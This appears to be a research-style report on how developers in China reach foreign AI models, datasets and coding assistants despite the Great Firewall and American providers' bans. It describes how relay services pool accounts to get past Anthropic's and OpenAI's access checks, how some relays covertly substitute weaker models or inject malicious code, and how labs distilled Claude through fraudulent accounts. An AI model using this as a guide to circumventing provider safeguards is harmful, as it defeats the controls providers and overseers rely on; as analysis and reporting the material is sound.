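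The university mirrors had never been a complete fallback. In March 2022, USTC Mirrors, at the University of Science and Technology of China, already described its container service as for campus use. Tsinghua's mirror still carries Docker's installation software, but TUNA's *Docker CE 软件仓库* warns that it is not a copy of Docker Hub. A programmer can therefore install Docker from Tsinghua and still have trouble finding container images to run.

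A smaller operator, QVQNetwork, also came under pressure and closed its general software mirror on 1 November 2024. Its *Notice of Planned Closure of mirrors.qvq.net.cn* (2024) attributes the closure to "increasing concerns regarding regulations and compliance requirements within China". Programmers now rely on small community mirrors and use a VPN for whatever those lack.

Officials may have acted against Docker Hub mirrors because Docker Hub carries ready-made tools for getting past the firewall, but GitHub and PyPI carry such tools too. Officials published no reason, so the operators of other mirrors can't tell what would lead to the same order against them.

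### ModelScope, Gitee and AI Studio

Chinese platforms are safer than mirrors because they have the state's approval. The largest for AI models is ModelScope, which Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started in November 2022. In July 2023 it had just over 1,000 models, according to L-Squared, and Chinese companies seemed reluctant to publish on a competitor's platform.

Both weaknesses have largely disappeared. ModelScope grew from 70,000 models in June 2025 to 170,000 in March 2026, according to Alibaba figures in GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). ("Magic Community" is a mistranslation of ModelScope's Chinese name.) Alibaba's rivals now publish there too. ModelScope's own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), lists Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek,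 Moonshot AI and Zhipu (Z.ai) among the contributors.

The most recent figures conflict. In November 2026 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that ModelScope served more than 33 million developers (Xinhua, *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push*, 2026). But *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation* (Wang, 2026) gives the number of models as only "more than 120,000". ModelScope may have deleted many models or changed how it counts them. The 120,000 figure may also come from the previous year's publicity, since the platform would have passed that number in about November 2025 at the growth rate Alibaba reported.

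Even the higher figure is small compared with Hugging Face's. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) counted about 2.56 million models and over 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face in 2026. That is about 15 times as many models as ModelScope has, and about 27 times its nearly 30,000 datasets. Most of the extra models are probably minor variants that few people would miss. The gap in datasets is likely to matter more, because a researcher working on an unusual problem may need a dataset that only a few dozen other people have ever used.

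Chinese mirrors and platforms carry most of the popular foreign models. In July 2025, for example, ModelScope announced that it had added Google's Gemma 3n and the German image model FLUX.1 Kontext within weeks of their release. GMT8 Press also mentions models from the French company Mistral. Coverage varies between mirrors and platforms, and MindNLP's developers advise users to check whether the one they choose has the model they want.

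The supply of open models has changed even more than the platforms have. L-Squared's count of Llama search results, about 200 on Gitee and over 9,000 on Hugging Face, dates from 2023, when many Chinese developers were building on Llama. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, and one would mean less today because a student in China can now download a strong Chinese open-weight model from a Chinese site. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that total downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models by August 2025. By March 2026 the Chinese lead was more than 400 million downloads.

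Gitee and Baidu's AI Studio are less useful as substitutes. Gitee, which won a government contract in 2020 to build a Chinese alternative to GitHub, had more than 10 million users and 25 million projects at the end of 2022, according to L-Squared. Gitee has since opened an AI section with copies of some Hugging Face models. But in May 2022 it announced that staff would review all code before making it public, which discourages the quick, informal sharing that makes GitHub valuable. Most foreign developers have no reason to post on Gitee, so a Chinese programmer who moves there loses contact with them.

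AI Studio hosts models and projects and lets users run them on Baidu's computers, so it partly replaces both Google's Colab and Hugging Face. As of 2023, contributors had to use PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework for training models. Most foreign research code uses PyTorch, and L-Squared noted that developers would have to convert it first. Current figures for either site's AI collection are hard to find.

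### Publishing on a blocked site

Chinese labs continue to release their models on Hugging Face. Colville noted in *_China_Chatbot_23* (June 2025) that Alibaba, DeepSeek and the state-affiliated Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all had pages there. An employee needs only one connection past the firewall to upload a model, and traffic leaving China largely escapes the slowdowns that affect downloads. The lab can put the same files on ModelScope for users in China.

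The Interim Measures do not prevent Chinese labs from releasing models on Hugging Face, because they cover services for the public in mainland China, and a Hugging Face page mainly serves people elsewhere. Officials seem happy with the result. Xinhua celebrated more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, and Wang reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. State media treat success on the site as a national achievement, although the Great Firewall prevents most people in China from opening it.

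This arrangement gives the labs much of what a foreign platform can offer, because developers abroad test their models, report faults and build new versions. The labs' engineers can read the comments if they have a connection to the platform, but a student in China who downloaded the same model from ModelScope doesn't see them.

### VPNs

A VPN gives users access to features that mirrors leave out. Its server abroad opens the blocked site and sends the pages back, and devices at the border can read the server's address but not the site's name. With a working VPN, a student can log in to Hugging Face, apply for access to a restricted model, post a question or run a notebook on Colab. Foreign AI services may still refuse the student because of their own bans.

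VPNs are better for reading than for moving large files. The firewall scans for VPN traffic as well as for blocked sites, so a server that works today may fail next week. Many people in China subscribe to small commercial services called "airports", which resell access to several foreign servers for a few dollars a month. Their plans usually have a monthly data limit, often a few hundred gigabytes, which is plenty for papers and documentation but too little to download a one-terabyte model.

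State Council rules from 1996, revised in 1997, require computers in China to connect to foreign networks through the gateways of the national telecommunications system. The rules apply regardless of what people read through the connection, so on paper a programmer who uses an unapproved VPN to read software documentation commits the same offence as someone who uses it to read a banned newspaper. Police can issue a warning, impose a fine of up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,200) and confiscate illegal earnings.

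In January 2017 the industry ministry announced a campaign against unlicensed connections, to run until March 2018. Its notice barred companies from building or leasing cross-border channels, including VPNs, for business without approval. Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese app store that July. In December a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang, who had sold VPN access for several years, to five and a half years in prison and a fine of 500,000 yuan.

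Ordinary users have faced much lighter penalties. Police seldom punish them, and when they do, the fine is often 1,000 yuan or less. The best-known exception is the programmer whose case L-Squared mentioned, a man surnamed Ma. In August 2023, police in Chengde, Hebei province, decided that he had used an unapproved connection while working remotely for a foreign company. They fined him only 200 yuan but confiscated 1.058 million yuan (about $145,000 at the time), his pay from 2019 to 2022, as illegal earnings. Ma maintained that most of the work had not required a VPN.

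Cases like Ma's are rare, but they change the risk for people who work with AI, because police can confiscate more from users who earn more through the connection. A student who reads papers and earns nothing from it risks a small fine, while a freelance engineer could in principle lose years of income. L-Squared thought the case might put off even people who already had a good VPN.

The rules for individual users appear to have changed little between then and late 2026. The cybercrime law that the Ministry of Public Security drafted in January 2026 would be a bigger change because it targets the tools and their suppliers. If it passes and the police enforce it strictly, the cheap services that students use would be the first to disappear because they are unlicensed.

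### Free access for Beijing students

Price is only part of what keeps people from reading blocked foreign sites. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang ran an 18-month field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, starting in late 2015. They gave some of the students free access to a tool for getting past the firewall. Nearly half of them never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

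Another group received the same free access plus four months of encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes with small cash rewards. These students began to read much more of it and kept doing so after the rewards stopped, and some later paid to keep the tool. It seems that most students in the first group had avoided foreign news because they did not know what it offered, and that a little experience was enough to create lasting demand.

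The experiment was about political news, so its take-up figures don't apply directly to AI. A student whose coursework fails because a model won't download has a reason to switch on a VPN, but a beginner who has never seen a foreign discussion of the problem may not think to look for one. The students in the experiment also came from elite universities. Free access might do even less for self-taught programmers elsewhere, who have fewer classmates to show them what foreign sites offer.

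### Licensed lines

A company that wants lawful, dependable access can lease a line from one of the three state-owned carriers. The carrier usually reserves capacity between the company's office in China and another office or data centre abroad. Staff send their traffic along the line and reach the open internet from the foreign end, which avoids the blocklists and the congestion on ordinary connections. A 100 Mbps line keeps its speed throughout the day, so it would carry a terabyte in about 22 hours.

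Carriers also sell premium international connections that are faster but still pass through the firewall, so they speed up access to GitHub but don't unblock Hugging Face. A small company that buys one by mistake may spend a lot and still be unable to open the site it wanted.

The 2017 notice allows leased lines for a company's internal office use. The carrier must keep a record of each customer, and the customer may not resell the connection or use it to run a telecommunications business. These terms suit a frontier lab well, but they stop a startup from splitting the cost of a line with another company. Even a modest line typically costs thousands of yuan a month, and the company needs an overseas site to connect it to.

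Universities have their own international connections through China's academic networks, but how much a student benefits depends on the campus. A professor with a funded project may have an approved connection in the laboratory, while an undergraduate in a dormitory may have only the ordinary campus network.

### Zones with wider access

The government has also experimented with more open access in a few places. In 2025 Hainan, an island province that Beijing is turning into a free-trade port, began offering a service called Global Connect. Employees of companies registered and operating on the island can apply to use the wider internet on their phones if they have a 5G plan with a Chinese carrier. Tourists and most residents don't qualify.

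Hainan officials had published a more ambitious plan in 2018 to let foreign visitors use Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in certain areas. It soon disappeared from the government's website. Global Connect may have lasted longer because employers vouch for the users and the state can withdraw any user's access.

Hetao is a research zone on the border between Shenzhen and Hong Kong. In 2023 the central government published a development plan for the Shenzhen side that promised easier movement of research data and better international connections. Those connections may still be filtered, as they are in many Chinese business parks, where a "dedicated international data channel" only shortens the route to the border. Hetao's main advantage may be its location, because a research group with rooms on both sides can put a computer in Hong Kong, where the Great Firewall does not apply.

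Neither zone is likely to change much for AI developers soon. Most of the leading labs are in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and they already have other lawful routes. The zones would help startups most, but only those willing to move there.

### Overseas offices and servers

The largest companies can avoid China's internet controls for some of their work by doing it abroad. Baidu opened an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014, and Alibaba and Tencent later set up research offices in the United States. ByteDance has large teams in Singapore and the US. Staff in these offices use the local internet, so they don't need a VPN or a licence.

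An overseas server helps most with very large datasets. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, publishes copies of billions of web pages, which many labs use as the starting point for their pre-training corpus. A single month's collection is about 80 terabytes compressed, and the files sit in an Amazon data centre in Virginia. At the median speed that Habib and colleagues measured from Beijing, downloading one collection would take nearly four months, by which time several newer ones would be available.

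A company with an Amazon account abroad can rent computers next to the data and clean it there. Its engineers remove spam, duplicates and pages in languages they don't need, then send only the remaining text to China. If that text comes to five terabytes, the transfer takes about a week even at the same slow speed. The company also needs less storage in China.

Bringing public text and software into China this way is generally lawful, although the training rules may prevent a company from using some of it in a public chatbot. An overseas office doesn't avoid every foreign restriction, because some American AI companies refuse to serve Chinese-owned firms wherever their offices are.

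Staff abroad can also go to conferences and talk informally with researchers from other labs about which methods failed, information that rarely appears in papers. This access has probably become more valuable now that leading AI staff in China need permission to travel. A lab evidently doesn't need an overseas office to build a strong model, since DeepSeek became a frontier lab with its researchers in Hangzhou and Beijing and no well-known research office abroad. But DeepSeek may have spent time rediscovering things it could have learned in conversation.

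### What the four users can reach

The four typical users differ more in how much time, money and legal risk it takes to get files than in which files they can get.

| User | Usual routes | What remains difficult | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Licensed line, overseas servers, its own internal copies | Informal contact with foreign researchers | Fees and staff time, both small beside the cost of computing |
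| University group | Approved campus connection, package mirrors, ModelScope | Very large datasets; access for students outside the lab | Waiting, and dependence on the university |
| Small startup | ModelScope, hf-mirror, sometimes a licensed line | Restricted models and many container images, if it has no line | Thousands of yuan a month for a line, or the legal risk of a cheap VPN |
| Self-taught student | hf-mirror, ModelScope, package mirrors | Restricted models, foreign forums, Google Scholar and Colab | Free for most files; a few dollars a month and some legal risk for the rest |

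At a frontier lab, one engineer can download a model or a container image through the licensed line and put it on an internal server, where hundreds of colleagues can get it within minutes. A five-person startup needs many of the same files but has to solve each access problem itself. If one of its engineers loses two days a month to failed downloads and broken mirrors, that is about a tenth of their working time.

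Students spend the least on access to foreign material but probably lose the most from the controls. A student in Zhengzhou with an ordinary laptop can legally download a good Chinese model, install PyTorch from Tsinghua's mirror and follow a Chinese tutorial. But when the tutorial stops working, the only solution may be on a foreign site that the student can't open.

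## Access to foreign AI models and coding assistants

A student whose code stops working can also ask an AI assistant. Chinese assistants are cheap and easy to reach, but Claude and ChatGPT are much harder to access. Mirrors don't help with that, and a user in China has to get past both the Chinese state's restrictions on foreign AI services and the companies' refusal to serve the country.

### How the two barriers went up

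OpenAI left China off its list of supported countries when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Early users needed both an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024, *Where there's a will there's a way*). The Great Firewall did not block ChatGPT's domain until three months after the launch.

| Date | Chinese side | Foreign companies' side |
|---|---|---|
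| 30 November 2022 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT without supporting China |
| February 2023 | Regulators reportedly tell large technology companies not to offer ChatGPT | |
| 2 March 2023 | The firewall blocks ChatGPT's domain | |
| 15 August 2023 | Rules requiring public AI services to register take effect | |
| 9 July 2024 | | OpenAI starts cutting off API traffic from China |
| September 2025 | | Anthropic extends its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad |
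| 8 June 2026 | The Ministry of State Security warns about relay services | |
| July 2026 | Alibaba bans Claude Code among its own staff | Anthropic steps up its detection of users in China |
| September 2026 | The CAC questions AI companies about data sent to Claude | |

At the end of August 2023, Baidu's Ernie Bot and several other Chinese chatbots opened to the public under the new rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have applied for approval, and they have little reason to because they refuse Chinese customers.

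Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule affected the largest Chinese companies most. Until then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy access to Claude like any other local business. Anthropic now refuses any company that is more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported country, wherever it operates. Some companies apparently kept using Claude anyway. According to Chang, Anthropic tightened its detection in July 2026 in response to reports that Ant Group and ByteDance were getting access through cloud services, VPNs and overseas entities.

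### What would change if only one barrier fell

If Beijing unblocked every foreign AI service and dropped the registration rule, but the American companies kept their own restrictions, the mainland would be in much the same position as Hong Kong. A student in Zhengzhou could load ChatGPT's home page without a VPN but would still need a foreign phone number, a foreign bank card or a borrowed account to use it.

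If OpenAI and Anthropic accepted Chinese customers and Beijing changed nothing, a frontier lab with a licensed line could sign up the same day. The Interim Measures would not stop its engineers from using a foreign coding assistant internally, but the data export rules would limit what code and data they could send. A small startup would need a VPN for ChatGPT but might not need one for Claude, whose address the firewall did not seem to block in 2024.

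Something close to this second case happened in July 2024, when OpenAI cut off its API but Microsoft said that eligible business customers in China could keep using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, from data centres outside the mainland. Chinese regulators do not seem to have objected. They might be less tolerant of a foreign chatbot with millions of Chinese users, and they could use the firewall to block Claude as quickly as they blocked ChatGPT.

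For a lab's own engineers, the main barrier is the American companies' refusal to sell, so most of what a lab loses by not having Claude is not due to China's information controls. Students and other casual users face both the refusal and the controls. The registration rule would stop a startup from building a foreign model into an app for the Chinese public even if the American company were willing to sell.

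The barriers also reinforce each other. Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai lawyer interviewed for China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), said that a lawful reseller of AI models needs Chinese licences and an official agreement with each model's developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have no authorised agents in mainland China, so a reseller of their models can't meet the second condition even if it has the licences.

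### How relay services get past both barriers

Relay services serve the many people who want Claude despite the restrictions. An operator collects many accounts and connects them to a server outside China. The customer's coding tool sends each request to that server, which passes it on through one of the accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic sees an account and an address in a permitted country. The Korean columnist 안 (2026) explains in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* that the customer only has to change one address in the tool's settings and can pay with WeChat Pay or Alipay. The customer therefore doesn't need a VPN, a foreign phone number or a foreign bank card.

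The cheapest deals cost about a tenth of the official price, according to ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens*. They come from sharing one subscription among dozens of people, collecting free trial credit and sometimes fraud. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks buyers want cheap access, a way around regional limits or, in some cases, data for distillation.

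The trade is hard to stop because nobody runs all of it. Zilan Qian, who studied the market for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that some businesses supply accounts, others run servers and others find customers. When Anthropic closes one group of accounts, suppliers still have more to sell and customers still want them.

The American security firm Team Cymru has produced the best count of relays so far. It confirmed 10,867 over eight days, and the number later grew to more than 80,000, Markovic reported in September 2026. Relays are servers, and their number doesn't equal the number of businesses, because one reseller can run many and a few friends can set one up to share a subscription. Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two free programs published on GitHub, which the firewall doesn't block. The relays were on 457 networks, none with more than about 11% of the total, so no single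 hosting company could shut the market down.

Team Cymru also examined the traffic of 304 relays in the United States. In eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to these relays and downloaded more than 7 terabytes. That is up to 440 megabytes of uploads per address per day, far more than one person could type. Each address may have been shared by many people or used by software that sent requests automatically.

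A smaller group of 17 relays connected straight to Anthropic's API and sent it about 58 times as much data as they got back, roughly 81 GB against 1.4 GB. Team Cymru thought the volume could fit large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't see the prompts or answers, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was using the relays for distillation.

Assuming about four bytes per token (the word fragments that models read and write), the 17 relays sent around 20 billion tokens and received at most 350 million. This ratio may point more towards ordinary programming than towards collecting training data. A coding assistant typically sends the model the relevant files and the conversation so far at every step, and gets back a few lines of code or a short command. Someone collecting training data usually wants a short question and a long answer. But 17 relays are a tiny sample, and someone collecting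 examples of programming work to train a model would produce the same pattern.

Customers can't be sure what they are buying. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 relays. One sold a "Gemini 2.5" that scored 37 on a medical test, while Google's own service scored nearly 84. The relay was presumably passing the questions to a cheaper model. Another team, led by Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student in California, tested more than 400 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code into their answers. This is especially dangerous with coding assistants, because programmers often run the code they are given.

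### Beijing's measures against relays in 2026

Shanghai police had acted before the central government commented publicly. In May 2026 a relay operator using the name Guapi announced on a technology forum that the service had closed. Police had held Guapi for 37 days on suspicion of illegally obtaining access to AI models, then released them on bail. Guapi expected to be convicted and had no money left to refund customers. Other operators closed their relays after reading the post.

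The Ministry of State Security's warning about leaks and resale of data followed on 8 June. The ministry blamed relays that kept customers' data on their servers without proper encryption, and objected that some operated "without proper qualification" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). It also mentioned unauthorised transfers of data abroad. But it accepted that some relays were legitimate. Many relays sell Chinese models lawfully.

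Suppliers soon became stricter too. One operator told China Newsweek that they had begun to demand an internet licence from new resellers, which only a registered company with at least 1 million yuan (about $145,000) in capital can get. Another operator had put the cost of opening a relay at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, so the licence requirement would exclude most people in the business.

Shao warned that bypassing a foreign company's account checks could count under Chinese criminal law as breaking into a computer system. The operator of a medium-sized relay, with 500,000 yuan a month in sales and more than 10,000 users, could face three to seven years in prison. Chinese police could thus end up enforcing Anthropic's ban on China. Some operators argue instead that sharing an account is lawful and that only those who use stolen cards or fake registrations break the law.

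Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July. This was the company's own decision, and Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese-owned firms from using the product, so the ban is little evidence of how strictly the state was acting. There were also reports of a directive restricting such tools at a state-owned firm in Shandong, and of police action against relays in Hangzhou. These reports give few details, so they are weaker evidence than the ministry's notice or the Shanghai case.

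None of this closed the market. Team Cymru recorded traffic from it more than two months after the ministry's warning. In early October, 안 relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that six of some 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district were selling access to American models. Relays were still advertising on Taobao, China's largest shopping site. In November, Chainalysis, an American company that traces cryptocurrency payments, published a survey of 100 relay services, 40 of which accepted cryptocurrency. It also found that payments from wallets it suspected were Chinese rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models, although it couldn't confirm why.

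The CAC may have had other priorities. Its summary of the summer's clean-up of AI services, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), reports the removal of 5.61 million items and action against more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, vulgar and violent content, impersonation and harm to children. The summary does not list relays among the targets, but this is weak evidence of tolerance because the police and the security ministry could have been handling them separately.

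Enforcement seems to have been selective. It scared some small operators into closing and probably made the rest more careful, but programmers could still buy access to Claude in November.

### Did the barriers reduce use?

Bao and colleagues tested whether scientists used ChatGPT less in countries where OpenAI did not offer it. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before publication. Early versions overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others.

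The researchers took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish each one, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then ran the classifier on about 106,000 preprints from arXiv and 234,000 from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine. The classifier was more accurate than two commercial detectors. It wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of papers that predated ChatGPT, and this error rate was not noticeably higher for countries without access to ChatGPT.

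By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access were Chinese, so the overall comparison is mostly about China. Bao and colleagues then adjusted for subject and month:

| Period | Biology and medicine | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| First ten weeks, to 5 February 2023 | No difference | 2.1 points lower without access, not statistically significant |
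| Whole period, to March 2024 | 7.9 points higher without access | 2.2 points higher without access |

The Great Firewall did not block ChatGPT for the first ten weeks, so that period helps separate the effects of the two barriers. OpenAI's ban was then the main obstacle in China, and it made no clear difference. Use was already higher in China before Ernie Bot opened to the public at the end of August 2023, so legal Chinese chatbots can't explain how the gap began, though they may have added to it later.

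This doesn't mean that the bans encouraged people to use ChatGPT. Chinese scientists have more reason than American ones to want help with English, and they might have used it even more if it had been freely available. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable, again with no clear difference in the first ten weeks. But scientists in China and South Korea may still differ in their English, pressure to publish or enthusiasm for AI. The study also compares countries, which is weaker evidence than following one country as a ban begins, as researchers could when Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT.

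The method would also miss scientists who used ChatGPT for programming but wrote their own abstracts. If this was more common in countries with legal access, the comparison would understate use there. The instructions that Bao and colleagues gave ChatGPT for polishing text may differ from what scientists typed. The classifier may also detect text from other language models.

The bigger problem is that the result may not extend to AI labs. A scientist can polish an abstract in a few minutes on a borrowed account, but an engineer using a coding assistant may send thousands of requests a day, which costs more and is easier for Anthropic to detect. The data also end before OpenAI cut off its API in July 2024 and before Anthropic introduced identity checks. The study is still fairly good evidence that, in 2023, the two barriers together didn't stop Chinese scientists who wanted ChatGPT from using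 it.

In July and August 2024, Xie, Li and Cheng interviewed 15 undergraduates at one of China's most prestigious universities for *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025). Two computer science students had got access to ChatGPT through internships in the AI industry and exchange studies in the United States, and described that access as legal. Two others, in philosophy and clinical medicine, had never used it because they had neither a VPN nor an overseas account. Other students bought VPNs, borrowed accounts from friends or paid intermediaries found on social media.

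These arrangements were unreliable. One student had shared an account with a boyfriend who was studying abroad and lost access when they separated. Another knew classmates who paid an intermediary and doubted that they were getting the real ChatGPT. The later audits of relays supported that suspicion. All 15 students had used Chinese chatbots without these access problems.

Xie and colleagues found their participants through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common any of this was. The participants were students at an elite university in a major city, with classmates abroad and internships at AI companies. Students elsewhere probably had fewer ways to get access to foreign AI tools.

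### Coding and testing at the labs

Chinese labs want foreign models for programming, testing and training. Training a large model requires a great deal of software, and a better coding assistant lets the same engineers write and repair more of it. The September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that the Chinese lab MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and improve its own software.

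Chinese coding assistants are the obvious alternative, and prices give some idea of how programmers rate them. According to *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the more reputable relays charged $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, while Z.ai charged $4.20 for its own GLM-5.2 and was struggling to compete. If that is right, many Chinese programmers thought Claude was worth paying nearly twice as much for, even with the risk of losing access or being given a different model. However, one forum post is weak evidence, and newer models have since replaced both.

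A lab needs far less access to foreign models for testing than for programming. To see how its model compares with the best foreign ones and where it falls behind, a few thousand questions may be enough, and a colleague abroad can run them in an afternoon. Reaching the genuine foreign model matters more than the amount of access, because if a relay secretly substitutes a weaker one, the lab will wrongly think it has caught up.

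### Distillation

Distillation needs the most access of the three. A lab collects a stronger model's answers and as much of the reasoning behind them as it can, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model on the rest. It may need millions of answers, so a lab that the provider has banned has to spread its questions over many accounts.

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A second report, on 10 September, named seven companies and described about 190 million exchanges. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, lists the largest campaigns:

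| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | About 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | Dates not given |
| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 | Dates not given |

Anthropic can count exchanges in its own traffic, but it has to infer who was behind each account, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much they improved the Chinese models.

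Relays can supply training data as well as access, because their servers can store every question and answer that passes through them. In May 2026, Qian found no proof that relays were systematically selling these records. In September, Anthropic said that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought relay customers' conversations with Claude from a data dealer and used them for distillation. A programmer who buys cheap access through a relay may therefore be unknowingly helping to train a Chinese model.

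The American advisory accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Citing the scale and sophistication of these campaigns, it describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. It also says distillation considerably shortened their development times and cut their costs.

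The advisory's dates for DeepSeek's training are inconsistent. It says the company trained its V3 and R1 models on the outputs of several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of the models it lists, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, so the agencies may have meant those versions. But the two American models can't have helped to make the original R1, which drew worldwide attention after its release in January 2025.

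China replied on 9 September, the day after the advisory appeared. The Commerce Ministry said that companies all over the world, including American ones, use distillation, and that it would respond firmly if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese firms. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance and open cooperation, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026). The two replies differ slightly, since the Commerce Ministry defended distillation and Mao played down the need for it.

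The American agencies and the Foreign Ministry disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A rough calculation partly supports each side. If each of Alibaba's 151 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50 times as many. Distilled answers on that scale can't replace a pre-training corpus, and a lab still needs chips and engineers to build a strong model first.

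But a small amount of good data can make a big difference in post-training. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own models, and the small models became far better at mathematics. Distillation could therefore explain much of a Chinese model's skill at reasoning or programming but little of its general knowledge. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the foreign answers, and no lab accused of distillation has published such a test.

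Until September, Chinese officials had mostly tolerated their companies' use of American models. Then the CAC summoned the seven companies in Anthropic's report and soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* and later accounts of its reporting. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. By early October, they had not decided on a penalty. Neither company had commented publicly when the investigation came to light.

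Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' questions to Claude. Someone using Moonshot's chatbot Kimi would see an answer that Claude had written. Real questions make better training data than invented ones and are harder for Anthropic to detect, but they can also contain secrets. According to Anthropic, a Kimi user with apparent links to the Chinese army uploaded footage from hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu, and engineers working on a local police system sent its data through DeepSeek, so both sets of data ended up on the American company's servers.

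안, who works with MiniMax on its South Korean business and so has an interest in the matter, thinks this explains why the Commerce Ministry and the CAC reacted so differently. The ministry was defending a practice that brings American capabilities into China, while the CAC was objecting to Chinese data going out. If so, a lab could go on distilling Claude without upsetting the CAC, as long as it made up its own questions. Alibaba's campaign, by far the largest in Anthropic's report, was not the focus of the investigation.

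## Rules on what Chinese models may be trained on

Once a foreign text is in China, separate rules cover whether a lab may train a public chatbot on it. These rules appear in three documents: the Interim Measures of 2023, a technical document of February 2024 called TC260-003, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025. Their wording on foreign material changed from version to version, and the biggest changes since early 2024 have favoured developers.

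### Which rules are binding

Only the Interim Measures are law. Officials published a stricter draft in April 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). It required providers to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no provider could guarantee for trillions of words. Under the final text, they only have to take effective measures to improve the data. The draft also seemed to cover research and development, which the final text exempts if the developer offers nothing to the public.

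The Chinese central government also dropped a planned fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Providers who break the Measures face penalties under other laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The research exemption is of little use to a frontier lab. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so a lab normally builds its public chatbot on the same base model it uses for research. That model's training data therefore has to meet the rules from the start.

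The Measures contain little about data beyond a requirement for "lawful sources". TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, provided the detail. It published a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, in October 2023, and the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, numbered TC260-003, in 2024. The final version has no legal force. But according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, it was the only official document with any detail on the security assessment that public services must pass, and companies widely follow documents of this kind.

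The national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, now serves the same purpose. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued it in April 2025. Its "GB/T" designation means that it is recommended rather than compulsory. Ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so may struggle to register its chatbot.

### How the treatment of foreign material changed

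| | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | National standard, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing domestic and foreign sources | Providers must combine them reasonably | The same, "if it is necessary" to use foreign data | The same; data with no foreign sources also passes |
| Information blocked under Chinese law | No use in training | No use in training; now also covers blocks based on policy documents | No such clause |
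| Base models not registered in China | No use, even in a provider's research and development | No use in public services | No such clause |
| Sources with over 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Go on a blacklist | No collection, no training | No collection, no training |

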